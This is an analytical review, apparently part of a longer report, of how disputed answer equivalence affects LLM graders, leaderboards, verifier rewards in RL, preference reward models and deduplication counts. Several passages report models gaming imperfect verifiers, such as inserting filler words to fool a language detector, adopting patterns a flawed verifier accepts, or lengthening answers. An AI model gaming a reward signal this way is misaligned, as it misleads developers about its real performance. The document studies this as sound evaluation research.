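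PEDANTS is also the name of the grader they trained on these rules. It first predicts the question type and which rule applies, then uses both predictions and the words shared by the two answers to mark the answer right or wrong. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden" and passes as an alias. "2021" has the same F1 against "Jan 20, 2021" but fails under the rule about dates if the question asks when Biden became president.

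People who apply the rules still disagree. Two raters each marked 6,626 short answers that didn't exactly match a reference answer. They disagreed on 801 (12.1%), and alpha was 0.75. In Bulian and colleagues' data, two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer differed 8% of the time. Some of the 801 disagreements were probably mistakes, but the rules also leave room for judgment. Li and colleagues accept "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" but reject "a rock" for "a boulder" because a rock can be any size. A rater who thinks size doesn't matter to the question could apply the rule about missing detail and accept "a rock".

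Experts also reverse their own judgments. Li and colleagues collected 504 answers from *Jeopardy!* that were hard to judge, including many whose rulings were later reversed. In one case, the expected answer was "laparoscope" and a contestant said "endoscope", the general name for instruments that look inside the body. The show first ruled this wrong and later accepted it. If a benchmark had recorded the first ruling, its gold label would have contradicted the final ruling.

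### Tolerances in current grader prompts

Language-model graders follow rules written in a prompt, and current prompts set quite different tolerances. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) includes a prompt for marking numbers with the rules "Missing units can be ignored" and, for decimals of different precision, "if the longer one rounds to match, ACCEPT". *CoSineVerifier* (2025) allows rounding to two decimal places. The grader for olympiad answers in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) requires exactly the same value. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a program that converts units and accepts anything within 5%.

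Suppose the reference answer is 32/11, or about 2.90909. Read literally, the four rules treat three possible answers as follows:

| Rule | 2.909 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same value | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Same after rounding to two decimal places | right | wrong | wrong |
| Same at the precision of the shorter decimal | right | right | wrong |
| Within 5% | right | right | right |

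Each rule suits some purpose. An error of 5% may be harmless in an estimate of a river's pollution, but a student who gives 2.8 for 32/11 has made a mistake. The environmental grader can also store several accepted values for one question when scientists use different sign conventions.

Units are harder to handle with one rule. *CoSineVerifier* accepts "16" for "16km". This is sensible if the question asks for kilometres, but otherwise a reader can't tell whether "16" means kilometres or miles. A developer who used this rule for training rewards would never penalise a model for leaving out the unit. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial exams, uses a more careful rule and accepts "18 months" for "1 year and 6 months" because the two are equal after conversion.

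*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tells its grader which differences between chemical names matter. The prompt counts acetic acid and ethanoic acid as the same substance, but copper sulphate with and without water in its crystals as different substances. It also treats words such as "powder" and "nanopowder" as packaging that doesn't change the substance. Many chemists would accept that, but someone studying the effects of particle size might not.

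Adding examples to a prompt can make a grader much more consistent with people. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of Korean factual questions, separates wrong answers from questions the model didn't attempt. Its grader had been marking some wrong answers as "not attempted". Adding three examples of such answers to the prompt raised the grader's agreement with experts on this distinction from 75.27% to 97.58%. The test used one model's answers, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

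### Answers missing from the reference list

A grader can compare two answers correctly and still give the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. One dataset lists only Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, but Columbus is now larger. If a model answers "Columbus", a grader that correctly judges the two answers to be different will mark the model's correct answer as wrong.

The question comes from EVOUNA, which *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) introduced for testing graders. It contains general knowledge questions, answers from five systems, including GPT-4, and human labels for whether each answer is correct. According to *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024), its builders removed questions with outdated reference answers, but evidently missed some.

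*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured how often EVOUNA's right-or-wrong labels are mistaken. Two people marked 400 EVOUNA answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the reference answers or the labels. About 30% of the answers labelled wrong in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled right were wrong. Both figures are weighted estimates, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which graders had disagreed.

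These errors can mostly be fixed by adding Columbus to the list or having the grader look up the facts. Disputes about how precise an answer must be are different, because a longer list of facts wouldn't settle them. Another EVOUNA question is where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and a model answered "Melbourne". The final human label was "correct", but a quiz judge could reasonably insist on the suburb.

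The two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 on the 233 answers chosen at random but only 0.50 on the 167 chosen because graders had disagreed about them. So people tend to disagree about the same answers that graders do. But incomplete or outdated lists of reference answers seem to cause more marking errors than disputes about meaning, at least in this dataset. In the researchers' earlier tests, a language model that saw only the reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers, mostly because the list was incomplete, and wrongly accepted five.

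### A grading error that changes a decision

Incorrect marks can also affect how a developer uses a model. A model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, but these probabilities are often too high or too low. Developers can adjust them with a rule fitted to graded answers. They usually keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and its label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

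*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested the effect of using exact match to label answers as right or wrong. Two models answered 300 questions and stated their confidence. The researchers used the exact-match labels to fit and choose rules for adjusting the confidence, then tested the chosen rules on new answers. Human annotators judged 141 of the new answers to be clearly correct or incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) but accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones.

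The chosen rules scored 0.239 Brier points better than the models' unadjusted confidence when answers were labelled by exact match, but 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when people labelled the same answers. The rules had learned to assign low confidence to correct answers. If a system showed users only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, these rules would remove 57.4 correct answers and only 7.8 wrong ones for every 100 answers given.

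A short calculation shows which grading errors matter. Let p be the confidence that a rule gives an answer, Y the human label and s the grader's label. The rule's squared error is (p − s)² with the grader's label and (p − Y)² with the human one. Expanding these squares produces the terms s² and Y², which cancel when one rule's error is subtracted from another's. If Δ is rule a's Brier score minus rule b's, and wᵢ is the weight of answer i, then

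Δₛ − Δ_Y = −2 Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

The left side is how much the grader distorts the comparison. The right side multiplies each grading error by the difference between the two rules' confidence in that answer.

For one correct answer that exact match rejected, an adjusted rule gave a confidence of 0.72 and the model's own confidence was 1.00. The human label marks the answer as right, so the squared errors are 0.28² ≈ 0.08 for the adjusted rule and 0 for the model's own confidence, which is better. The exact-match label marks it as wrong, so the squared errors are 0.72² ≈ 0.52 and 1, and the adjusted rule looks much better. The difference between the two errors shifts by 0.56 in the adjusted rule's favour, which matches the formula's result of −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56.

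If two rules give an answer the same confidence, its label can't affect the choice between them, even if the label is wrong or contested. Errors do the most damage when they all go in the same direction, as those of exact match did, because each wrongly rejected answer favours the rule that gave it less confidence. Running a grader several times and averaging the results removes random errors but not errors that share a direction.

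The effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the test with 255 new questions. An adjusted rule again looked better under exact match, but with human labels it was worse by only 0.017 (the interval, −0.031 to 0.060, includes zero). The gap is clearer, at 0.051, if refusals to answer count as failures. The pilot shows that bad labels can reverse the choice of rule, but the second test suggests that the harm may often be small.

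### How the graders compare

The researchers also built a grader, FactForm, to reduce these errors. It accepts an answer that matches a reference answer. Otherwise, it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia, which a language model compiles without seeing the answer. The model fills in a form with fixed options, and a program converts the form into a score from 0 to 1. A false statement about what the question asks lowers the score even if the main answer matches.

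They tested FactForm and eight other graders on 998 EVOUNA answers that they hadn't used in developing it. The table is based on the 384 of these that people had marked correct or incorrect:

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 for correct answers | Average of the two errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
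| Reference answer occurs in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Exact match does so badly because it rejects any answer a chatbot puts in a full sentence. BEM and PEDANTS fix much of this but are too lenient on wrong answers. The LLM judges are much stricter on wrong answers, but only the five-point judge does better than PEDANTS on correct answers, and only by a tiny amount.

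FactForm's advantage comes almost entirely from correct answers that the reference lists miss. On answers that EVOUNA already marks right, the judge that chooses between right and wrong has a lower error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the underlying model, FactForm's average error was no lower than the judges' on the answers they all scored, though it still ranked answers better. The main lesson is probably that graders need better facts, since giving the LLM judges the same Wikipedia notes lowered their errors too.

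FactForm has a lower error than the best judge whichever annotator settles the disputed human labels. If every dispute goes to the stricter annotator, FactForm's error is 0.101 and the best judge's is 0.126. If every dispute goes to the other annotator, the errors are 0.085 and 0.128.

### Changes in leaderboards

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the largest recent change in a leaderboard, which came from re-marking the maths answers of 3,751 models with a new grader. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, and some models climbed 200 places or more in the overall ranking. The old program had often failed to find the final answer because the model hadn't introduced it with the expected words, so the change had little to do with meaning. A few corrections did depend on what counts as the same answer, such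 as accepting 0.333333 for 1/3, which a grader requiring exact equality would reject.

The choice of criterion can still move scores by a few points. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a set of short factual questions. They had an LLM judge mark each answer ten times and examined the answers where its verdicts varied most. One recurring problem was approximate numbers, as when the reference answer was 200 stars per hour and the model's answer was 180. When the researchers added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

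Changing the judge has a similar effect. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, re-marked the answers of 11 models with a different LLM judge and the same instructions. The two judges agreed on 80.6% to 92.1% of answers, depending on the model. The models' ranking by calibrated accuracy stayed much the same, but their ranking by the share of answerable questions they got right depended more on the judge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also swapped judges and found slightly different rankings, though none of the changes was statistically significant.

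Small changes in marking matter when the leading models have similar scores. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 77% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for Gemini 3 Pro on science olympiad problems, with GPT-5 judging whether answers were equivalent. The benchmark's public olympiad set has 100 questions, so one point on that set is one question. Most of the answers are numbers or formulas, so few are likely to be contested, but changing the mark on one answer would be enough to close a one-point gap.

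### A range instead of a score

Suppose 82% of a model's answers are clearly right, 12% are clearly wrong and 6% are contested. A grader that rejects every contested answer gives the model a score of 82%, and one that accepts them all gives it 88%. Both scores are defensible, so it is more accurate to report a range from 82% to 88%.

About 6% of short factual answers could plausibly be in dispute. Li and colleagues' raters disagreed on 12.1% of the answers that did not exactly match a reference answer. In the pilot that compared confidence rules, 74 of 141 answers did not match. If raters disagreed on those at the same rate, about 6% of all the answers would be in dispute, although some of the disputes would come from careless mistakes.

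Suppose a second model has 79% clearly right answers and 6% contested ones, so its range is 79% to 85%. The two models' ranges overlap, but whether a stricter or more lenient grader would reverse their order depends on why the answers are contested. For example, the first model's contested answers might all leave out the month of an event, while the second model's all round a number.

| How the grader treats contested answers | First model | Second model |
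|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 82 | 79 |
| Accepts all of them | 88 | 85 |
| Accepts rounded numbers but not missing months | 82 | 85 |
| Accepts missing months but not rounded numbers | 88 | 79 |

The first model leads by three points if the grader treats both kinds of answer alike, but trails by three if the grader accepts only rounded numbers. The order reverses whenever the grader accepts the second model's contested answers more than 50 percentage points more often than the first's. Such a large difference is hard to reach, which may be why the judge swaps changed scores more than rankings. If the models were only one point apart, a difference of more than about 17 percentage points would reverse the order.

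Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow the range of scores that contested answers allow. For a score of 85%, the usual 95% margin for sampling error is about seven points either way with 100 questions and about two with 1,000. The contested share stays at 6% if the new questions are like the old ones. A disputed criterion may therefore matter less than sampling error on a small benchmark, but it can matter more on a large one.

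Partial credit doesn't remove the problem. If each contested answer gets half a point, the first model scores 85, and a reader can't tell that the score could have been 82 or 88. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, sends borderline and low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers. This should catch many of the judge's mistakes, but the reviewers still need to know whether, for example, a rounded number is acceptable.

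A benchmark's builders could find most of the contested answers with fairly little effort by marking everything twice, once with the strictest reasonable instructions and once with the most lenient. People would then need to check only the answers whose marks differ. The method would miss an answer such as "Columbus" if the reference list contained only "Cleveland", because it would be marked wrong under both sets of instructions.

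## Effect on the rewards used in training

Disagreement about whether two answers are equivalent can affect the rewards used in training, and so change the model itself rather than just its benchmark score. Developers reward answers in two main ways. One is to use a verifier, which compares each answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. People who disagree about whether the two are equivalent will dispute the verdict. The other is to use a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. In this case, some raters will call a pair a tie while others prefer one of the answers.

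### How a verifier's errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier gives 1 point for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Its false-positive rate, a, is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Its false-negative rate, b, is the share of correct answers it rejects. An incorrect answer then earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a single formula covers both cases:

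expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

If a verifier accepts 5% of incorrect answers (a = 0.05) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.20), incorrect answers earn an average reward of 0.05 and correct ones earn 0.80. The difference is 0.75, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier.

Training depends on this difference. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The advantage determines how strongly training makes similar answers more or less likely. If half the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.425, and a correct answer has an expected advantage of 0.375. With a perfect verifier, the advantage would be 0.5, so the ratio of the two is 0.75. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the ratio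 slightly here, to 0.76.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this formula to interpret 58 studies of verifier errors. They find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes a and b both 0.4 and leaves a signal of only 0.2. The model still reached 72.02% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were right, but another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. If a and b add up to more than 1, incorrect answers earn more reward than correct ones and training makes the model worse.

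### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi also collect measured error rates. Three of their examples give both a and b, so the size of the signal follows from the formula:

| Verifier | a | b | Signal (1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on competition maths | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 |
| LLM judge on the same problems | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 |
| A maths reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 |

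Rule-based checkers compare answers using fixed rules. They rarely accept a wrong answer in maths, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

The 14% figure comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three popular rule-based checkers. Such checkers may not recognise, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same length of time. Wrong rejections were more common for stronger models, because these models solve harder problems whose answers are harder to compare. When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers during training, the trained model's average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. With a verifier that the researchers had trained to be more accurate, the score was only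 55.6, because the model had learned to produce patterns that this verifier wrongly accepted.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *TinyV*. They had two language models re-mark 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers as the paper's abstract says, so it isn't b. Calculating b also requires knowing how many correct answers the checker accepted. If it accepted 700 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the other 300 were correct too, b would be 14%. If it accepted only 300, again all correct, and the same share of the rejected answers were correct, b would be 47%.

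False negatives can also prevent the model from learning anything from a question, because if every answer earns a reward of 0, all the advantages are 0. Early in training, Xu and colleagues' checker marked every answer wrong for about 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. Using it in training raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for one model and from 57.17% to 59.97% for another. For the lower-scoring model, nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which they had built from answers that are hard to check. An LLM judge marked that benchmark, so the model may partly have learned which forms of answer language models accept.

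### When the correct verdict is in dispute

All of these rates depend on someone knowing which answers are correct. Xu and colleagues list "1.3%" for "1.27%" and "85.71" for 600/7 as wrongly rejected answers, but a teacher who had asked for exact values would reject both. Gupta and Joshi define true correctness as the reward the designer intends, so b depends on the designer's criterion.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) mostly avoids disputes over whether two answers match by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning. Four verifier set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and even adding a full stop could lead to a rejection. Xin reports differences such as missing units separately, as ambiguity about what the verifier should accept. Many false negatives are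 therefore software faults that people can agree on even if they disagree about whether "1945" and "September 1945" mean the same thing.

Truly contested answers may be fewer, but a small share can have a large effect. One example is the model whose answers were 82% clearly right, 12% clearly wrong and 6% contested. If the developer wants contested answers accepted and the verifier rejects them, b is 6/88, or about 0.07, and the signal is 0.93. If the developer wants them rejected and the verifier accepts them, a is 6/18, or about 0.33, and the signal is 0.67. The contested answers reduce the signal more in the second case because this model gives few incorrect answers, and the contested ones make up a third of them.

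Errors on contested answers are also unlikely to be random. If a verifier accepts rounded numbers, the model can learn to round.

### Why uneven error is worse

Suppose a model always gives the correct closing time, writing it half the time as "17:00" and half the time as "5 p.m." The verifier rejects "17:00" 40% of the time and "5 p.m." 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.60 for "17:00", 0.90 for "5 p.m." and 0.75 overall. The expected advantage is −0.15 for "17:00" and +0.15 for "5 p.m.", so training pushes the model towards "5 p.m." A verifier that rejected both forms 25% of the time would give the same overall average but favour neither form.

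Once the model writes only "5 p.m.", its average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.90. The measured value of b has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10, although the verifier is the same. The developer would see steady progress, even though all the model's answers were already correct before training and still are.

Training the model not to answer "17:00" does little harm. But the verifier might instead reject "At 5 p.m., but last entry is at 4:30" more often than "At 5 p.m.", perhaps because it requires mutual entailment. Training would then teach the model to leave out the last entry time, which a visitor needs to know.

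In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the effect of uneven verifier errors on sums, where a program can always check the true answer. In one experiment, the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common way of laying out formulas. The models stopped using that layout and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. In a more extreme experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, while another inserted repeated English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language.

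Wrongly accepted answers did more lasting harm. When the verifier also accepted sums that were close but wrong, the models improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50 nearly every answer earned a reward, so the rewards gave the models little to learn from. The results were even worse when the verifier accepted close answers only if they were above the true value, or only if they were below it, although this verifier made fewer errors at the start. A tolerance that is harmless in a test may therefore be a poor training reward if the developer wants exact answers. But these were artificial errors on simple arithmetic, so the effects could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

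A model can avoid a phrasing that a verifier rejects, but rephrasing doesn't help when the verifier rejects correct answers to a particular kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Among 750 training questions, one model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict LLM judge rejected 11 of those answers. These correct answers therefore earned about 0.08 on average, much less than the 0.5 for saying "I don't know".

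After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten them. In another test with a more lenient grader, the researchers changed only the 12 verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

The judge in this experiment decided whether answers were true without a reference answer, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about equivalence. It does show that a small number of wrong verdicts can matter if they share a feature. Another of Yue and Vance's findings is closer to the closing-time example. When a grader favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

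*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a developer observes during training, including the rewards, is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The developer needs separate checks of whether answers are correct. When people disagree about whether an answer means the same thing as the reference answer, those checks also need a stated criterion for deciding.

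### Partial rewards and abstention

A developer could give contested answers a partial reward, such as 0.45 for an answer that 45% of raters would accept. Clearly correct answers would still earn 1, so training would steer the model towards answers that nearly everyone accepts, such as "September 1945" instead of "1945". That is often worth teaching, but no developer could ask a panel of raters about every answer produced in training. Even Egashira and colleagues' fairly small training runs produced 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total.

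Researchers have instead tried partial rewards that a program can calculate. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model's own probabilities. The model reasons about a question several times. For each piece of reasoning s, the program finds the probability that the model would go on to give its own answer x, and the probability that it would give the reference answer x*. The reward for x is

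Σ P(x | s) × P(x* | s) / Σ P(x | s)

Suppose the reference answer is 14, and there are two pieces of reasoning. One leads to 14 with probability 0.9 and to 13 with probability 0.1. The other leads to 14 with probability 0.2 and to 13 with probability 0.8. The reward for answering 13 is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.28

and the reward for 14 is about 0.77. In a real example from Xiao and colleagues, 13 earned 0.313, 14 earned 0.752 and 94 earned almost nothing.

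The method did well in the paper's tests on maths and general questions, but its rewards aren't soft labels. Nobody would accept 13 when the correct answer is 14, but 13 earned almost a third of a point because the model's reasoning sometimes led to either number. The average reward over all the model's answers is also the same as it would be with exact match.

*RLPR* (2025) uses a simpler reward, the average probability the model assigns to each word or word fragment in the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this reward separates right from wrong answers to general questions much better than fixed rules do, but that probability-based rewards are still too low for correct paraphrases. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) concerns instructions with several requirements, of which a response may meet only some. A reward of 0.5 could then mean that the response meets half the requirements, even if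 every rater agrees on which ones it meets.

A verifier could also abstain. If the developer left contested answers out of both the group average and the update, training would neither encourage nor discourage them, so the model would not learn one side of a dispute by accident. But it would also get no guidance on whether to round or to give the month, and it would learn very little from any kind of question whose answers were mostly contested. Abstention appears to be largely untested as a training reward.

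### How a reward model treats ties

For requests such as "Write a friendly reply to this email", there is no reference answer. Developers instead show raters two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

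Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the gap that fits best is

r_A − r_B = ln (share preferring A / share preferring B)

The formula doesn't allow for ties. Suppose 50% of raters call two answers equivalent, 40% prefer A and 10% prefer B. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining votes and the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A has 65% of the votes and the reward gap is ln (0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62.

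A form that doesn't allow ties makes the result depend on how undecided raters choose. They might all pick the longer answer, for example:

| Treatment of the 50% who see no difference | Share for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 1.39 |
| Count each as half a vote | 65% | 0.62 |
| Make them choose, and all pick A | 90% | 2.20 |
| Make them choose, and all pick B | 40% | −0.41 |

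The raters' opinions are the same in every row, but the reward can more than triple or change sign. The last two rows are extremes. Raters who chose at random would give 0.62, the same as half votes.

Dropping ties is most misleading when nearly everyone sees a tie. If 98% of raters call two answers equivalent, 1.6% prefer A and 0.4% prefer B, dropping the ties gives a reward gap of 1.39, while counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives only 0.02. The larger gap correctly describes the 2% of raters who see a difference, but a chatbot also serves people who see none.

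Later training can magnify the gap. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Training that fully optimises the reward minus this penalty multiplies the model's earlier odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.5, dropping the ties multiplies those odds by 16, while counting them as half votes multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

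### What raters disagree about in preference data

Ties seem to be involved in most disagreements of this kind. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers and could pick either answer or a tie. The researchers used the judgments of five people, whose agreement had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers excluded a sixth person who agreed less with the others, so the full range of opinion was somewhat wider.

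A similar figure follows from the results in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). In that study, 33 students judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two students judging each pair. The two made the same choice on 59% of the pairs. If "no preference" counts as compatible with any choice, agreement rises to 81%. So a little over half of the disagreement (22 of 41 percentage points) came from pairs where only one student had a preference.

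The students also rated each response separately from 1 to 5. If disagreement came mainly from the responses, the same items should have divided the students in both tasks. The overlap between the most disputed items in the two tasks was only 0.25, where 1 means the same items. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that how the question is put matters more than the individual item, which fits the view that a vague question causes much of the disagreement. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because with two raters per item, whether they disagree is largely luck, which would also keep the overlap low.

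An earlier paper, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argued that standard reward models wrongly treat disagreement in preference data as noise. It traced disagreements to causes including unclear requests and different tastes in style, as well as mistakes.

These three papers study which answer is better, so they are mainly evidence about taste. A tie in Casu and colleagues' data means two answers are equally good, not that they have the same meaning. Two quite different poems can be equally good, and two replies with the same content can differ in quality because of their tone. Dsouza and Kovatchev told their students to judge "quality" and deliberately did not define it. Xu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Xin do study whether two answers are equivalent, but mostly in mathematics, where people disagree less about meaning than they do with ordinary sentences.

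A preference dataset could separate judgments of meaning from preferences by asking raters both whether the answers say the same thing and which one they would rather receive. Suppose that, of the 50% who called the two answers equivalent, 30 percentage points prefer A's wording and 20 prefer B's. A then has 70% of the votes overall, and the reward gap is about 0.85. The developer would also know that many of the votes concern only wording, and could exclude them when training a model to get its facts right.

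## Effect on removing duplicates and counting distinct answers

Grading compares each answer with a reference answer, so a disputed verdict usually changes one mark. Removing duplicates compares the items in a collection with each other, so a single disputed verdict can determine whether two groups of items are merged.

The usual procedure begins with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v line up:

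(u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two vectors' matching numbers by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Researchers choose a threshold, and the program merges texts whose vectors score above it.

AI developers use this procedure to remove repeated documents from training data and to search that data for reworded test questions. Other researchers use it to count how many different ideas a model produces. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) used a similarity threshold of 0.8 to count GPT-4's ideas for products that students might buy. A self-heating mug and a desk lamp scored 0.36. A "MiniMend Sewing Kit" and a "QuickFix Clothing Repair Kit" scored 0.82, so they counted as one idea. Many people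 would agree, but the second kit also contains fabric glue, which would help a student who can't sew.

### Three suggestions and the number of ideas

Suppose a model suggests a travel sewing kit, a clothing repair kit with needles and fabric glue, and a tube of fabric glue. A rater might reasonably say that the sewing kit matches the repair kit, that the repair kit matches the glue, and that the sewing kit doesn't match the glue. These verdicts aren't transitive, so the number of ideas depends on the rule for merging:

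| Rule for merging | Number of ideas |
|---|---|
| Merge everything that a chain of matches connects | 1 |
| Merge only if every pair in the group matches | 2 |
| Merge only identical proposals | 3 |
| Count a suggestion as new if it matches no earlier one | 1 or 2, depending on the order |

Meincke and colleagues use the last rule. With this rule, the count is two if the repair kit comes last, because the sewing kit and the glue already count as separate ideas. In any other order, the count is one. Requiring every pair in a group to match always gives two, but the repair kit could go in a group with either the sewing kit or the glue.

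If a second rater says the repair kit doesn't match the glue, merging answers linked by a chain of matches gives two ideas instead of one. In a larger collection, a single judgment like this could keep two groups of a hundred items each from being merged.

Large collections also create more chances for error, since 4,000 ideas form almost eight million pairs. Suppose a program wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different ideas, and its errors are independent. A grader with that error rate would get one mark in 1,000 wrong. But when the program compares a new idea with 1,000 earlier ones, it has a 63% chance of making at least one false match.

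### How people group answers

For *Answer Consolidation*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2022) built a dataset called QUASI, which began with 5,000 Quora questions and ten sentences from the web for each. Three crowd workers grouped the sentences by the answers they contained. Two sentences belong together if each answers the yes-or-no question made from the other. For example, "Coffee can make you slim down" answers "Can coffee help you with weight loss?", and "Coffee can help you with weight loss" answers "Can coffee make you slim down?", so they belong together. "Coffee can relieve headache" answers neither question, so it belongs in a different group.

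Workers agreed on 84.8% of pairs, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.46. These figures imply that workers would have agreed on about 72% of pairs by chance, because most of the sentences gave different answers.

Workers set aside 2.6% of the sentences as hard to place. These sentences contained several answers. For example, one recommends the San Diego Zoo, Balboa Park and SeaWorld. Such a sentence overlaps with several groups, as the repair kit does.

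The final QUASI dataset keeps only the 24,006 of 37,588 sentences whose grouping all three workers agreed on, so it doesn't test programs on the contested ones. The criterion also seems to change within the paper. Zhou and colleagues' test requires each answer to entail the other, but when they analyse a program's mistakes, they call some answers redundant although the entailment runs only one way.

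*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) shows experts three comments on the same lesson or essay and asks which one differs most, instead of asking whether two texts are the same. With the three products, raters would probably split between the sewing kit and the glue and seldom choose the repair kit, so their votes would show that the repair kit is the middle of the chain. But this method doesn't produce a count of distinct answers, because someone still has to decide how different the odd one must be to count as separate.

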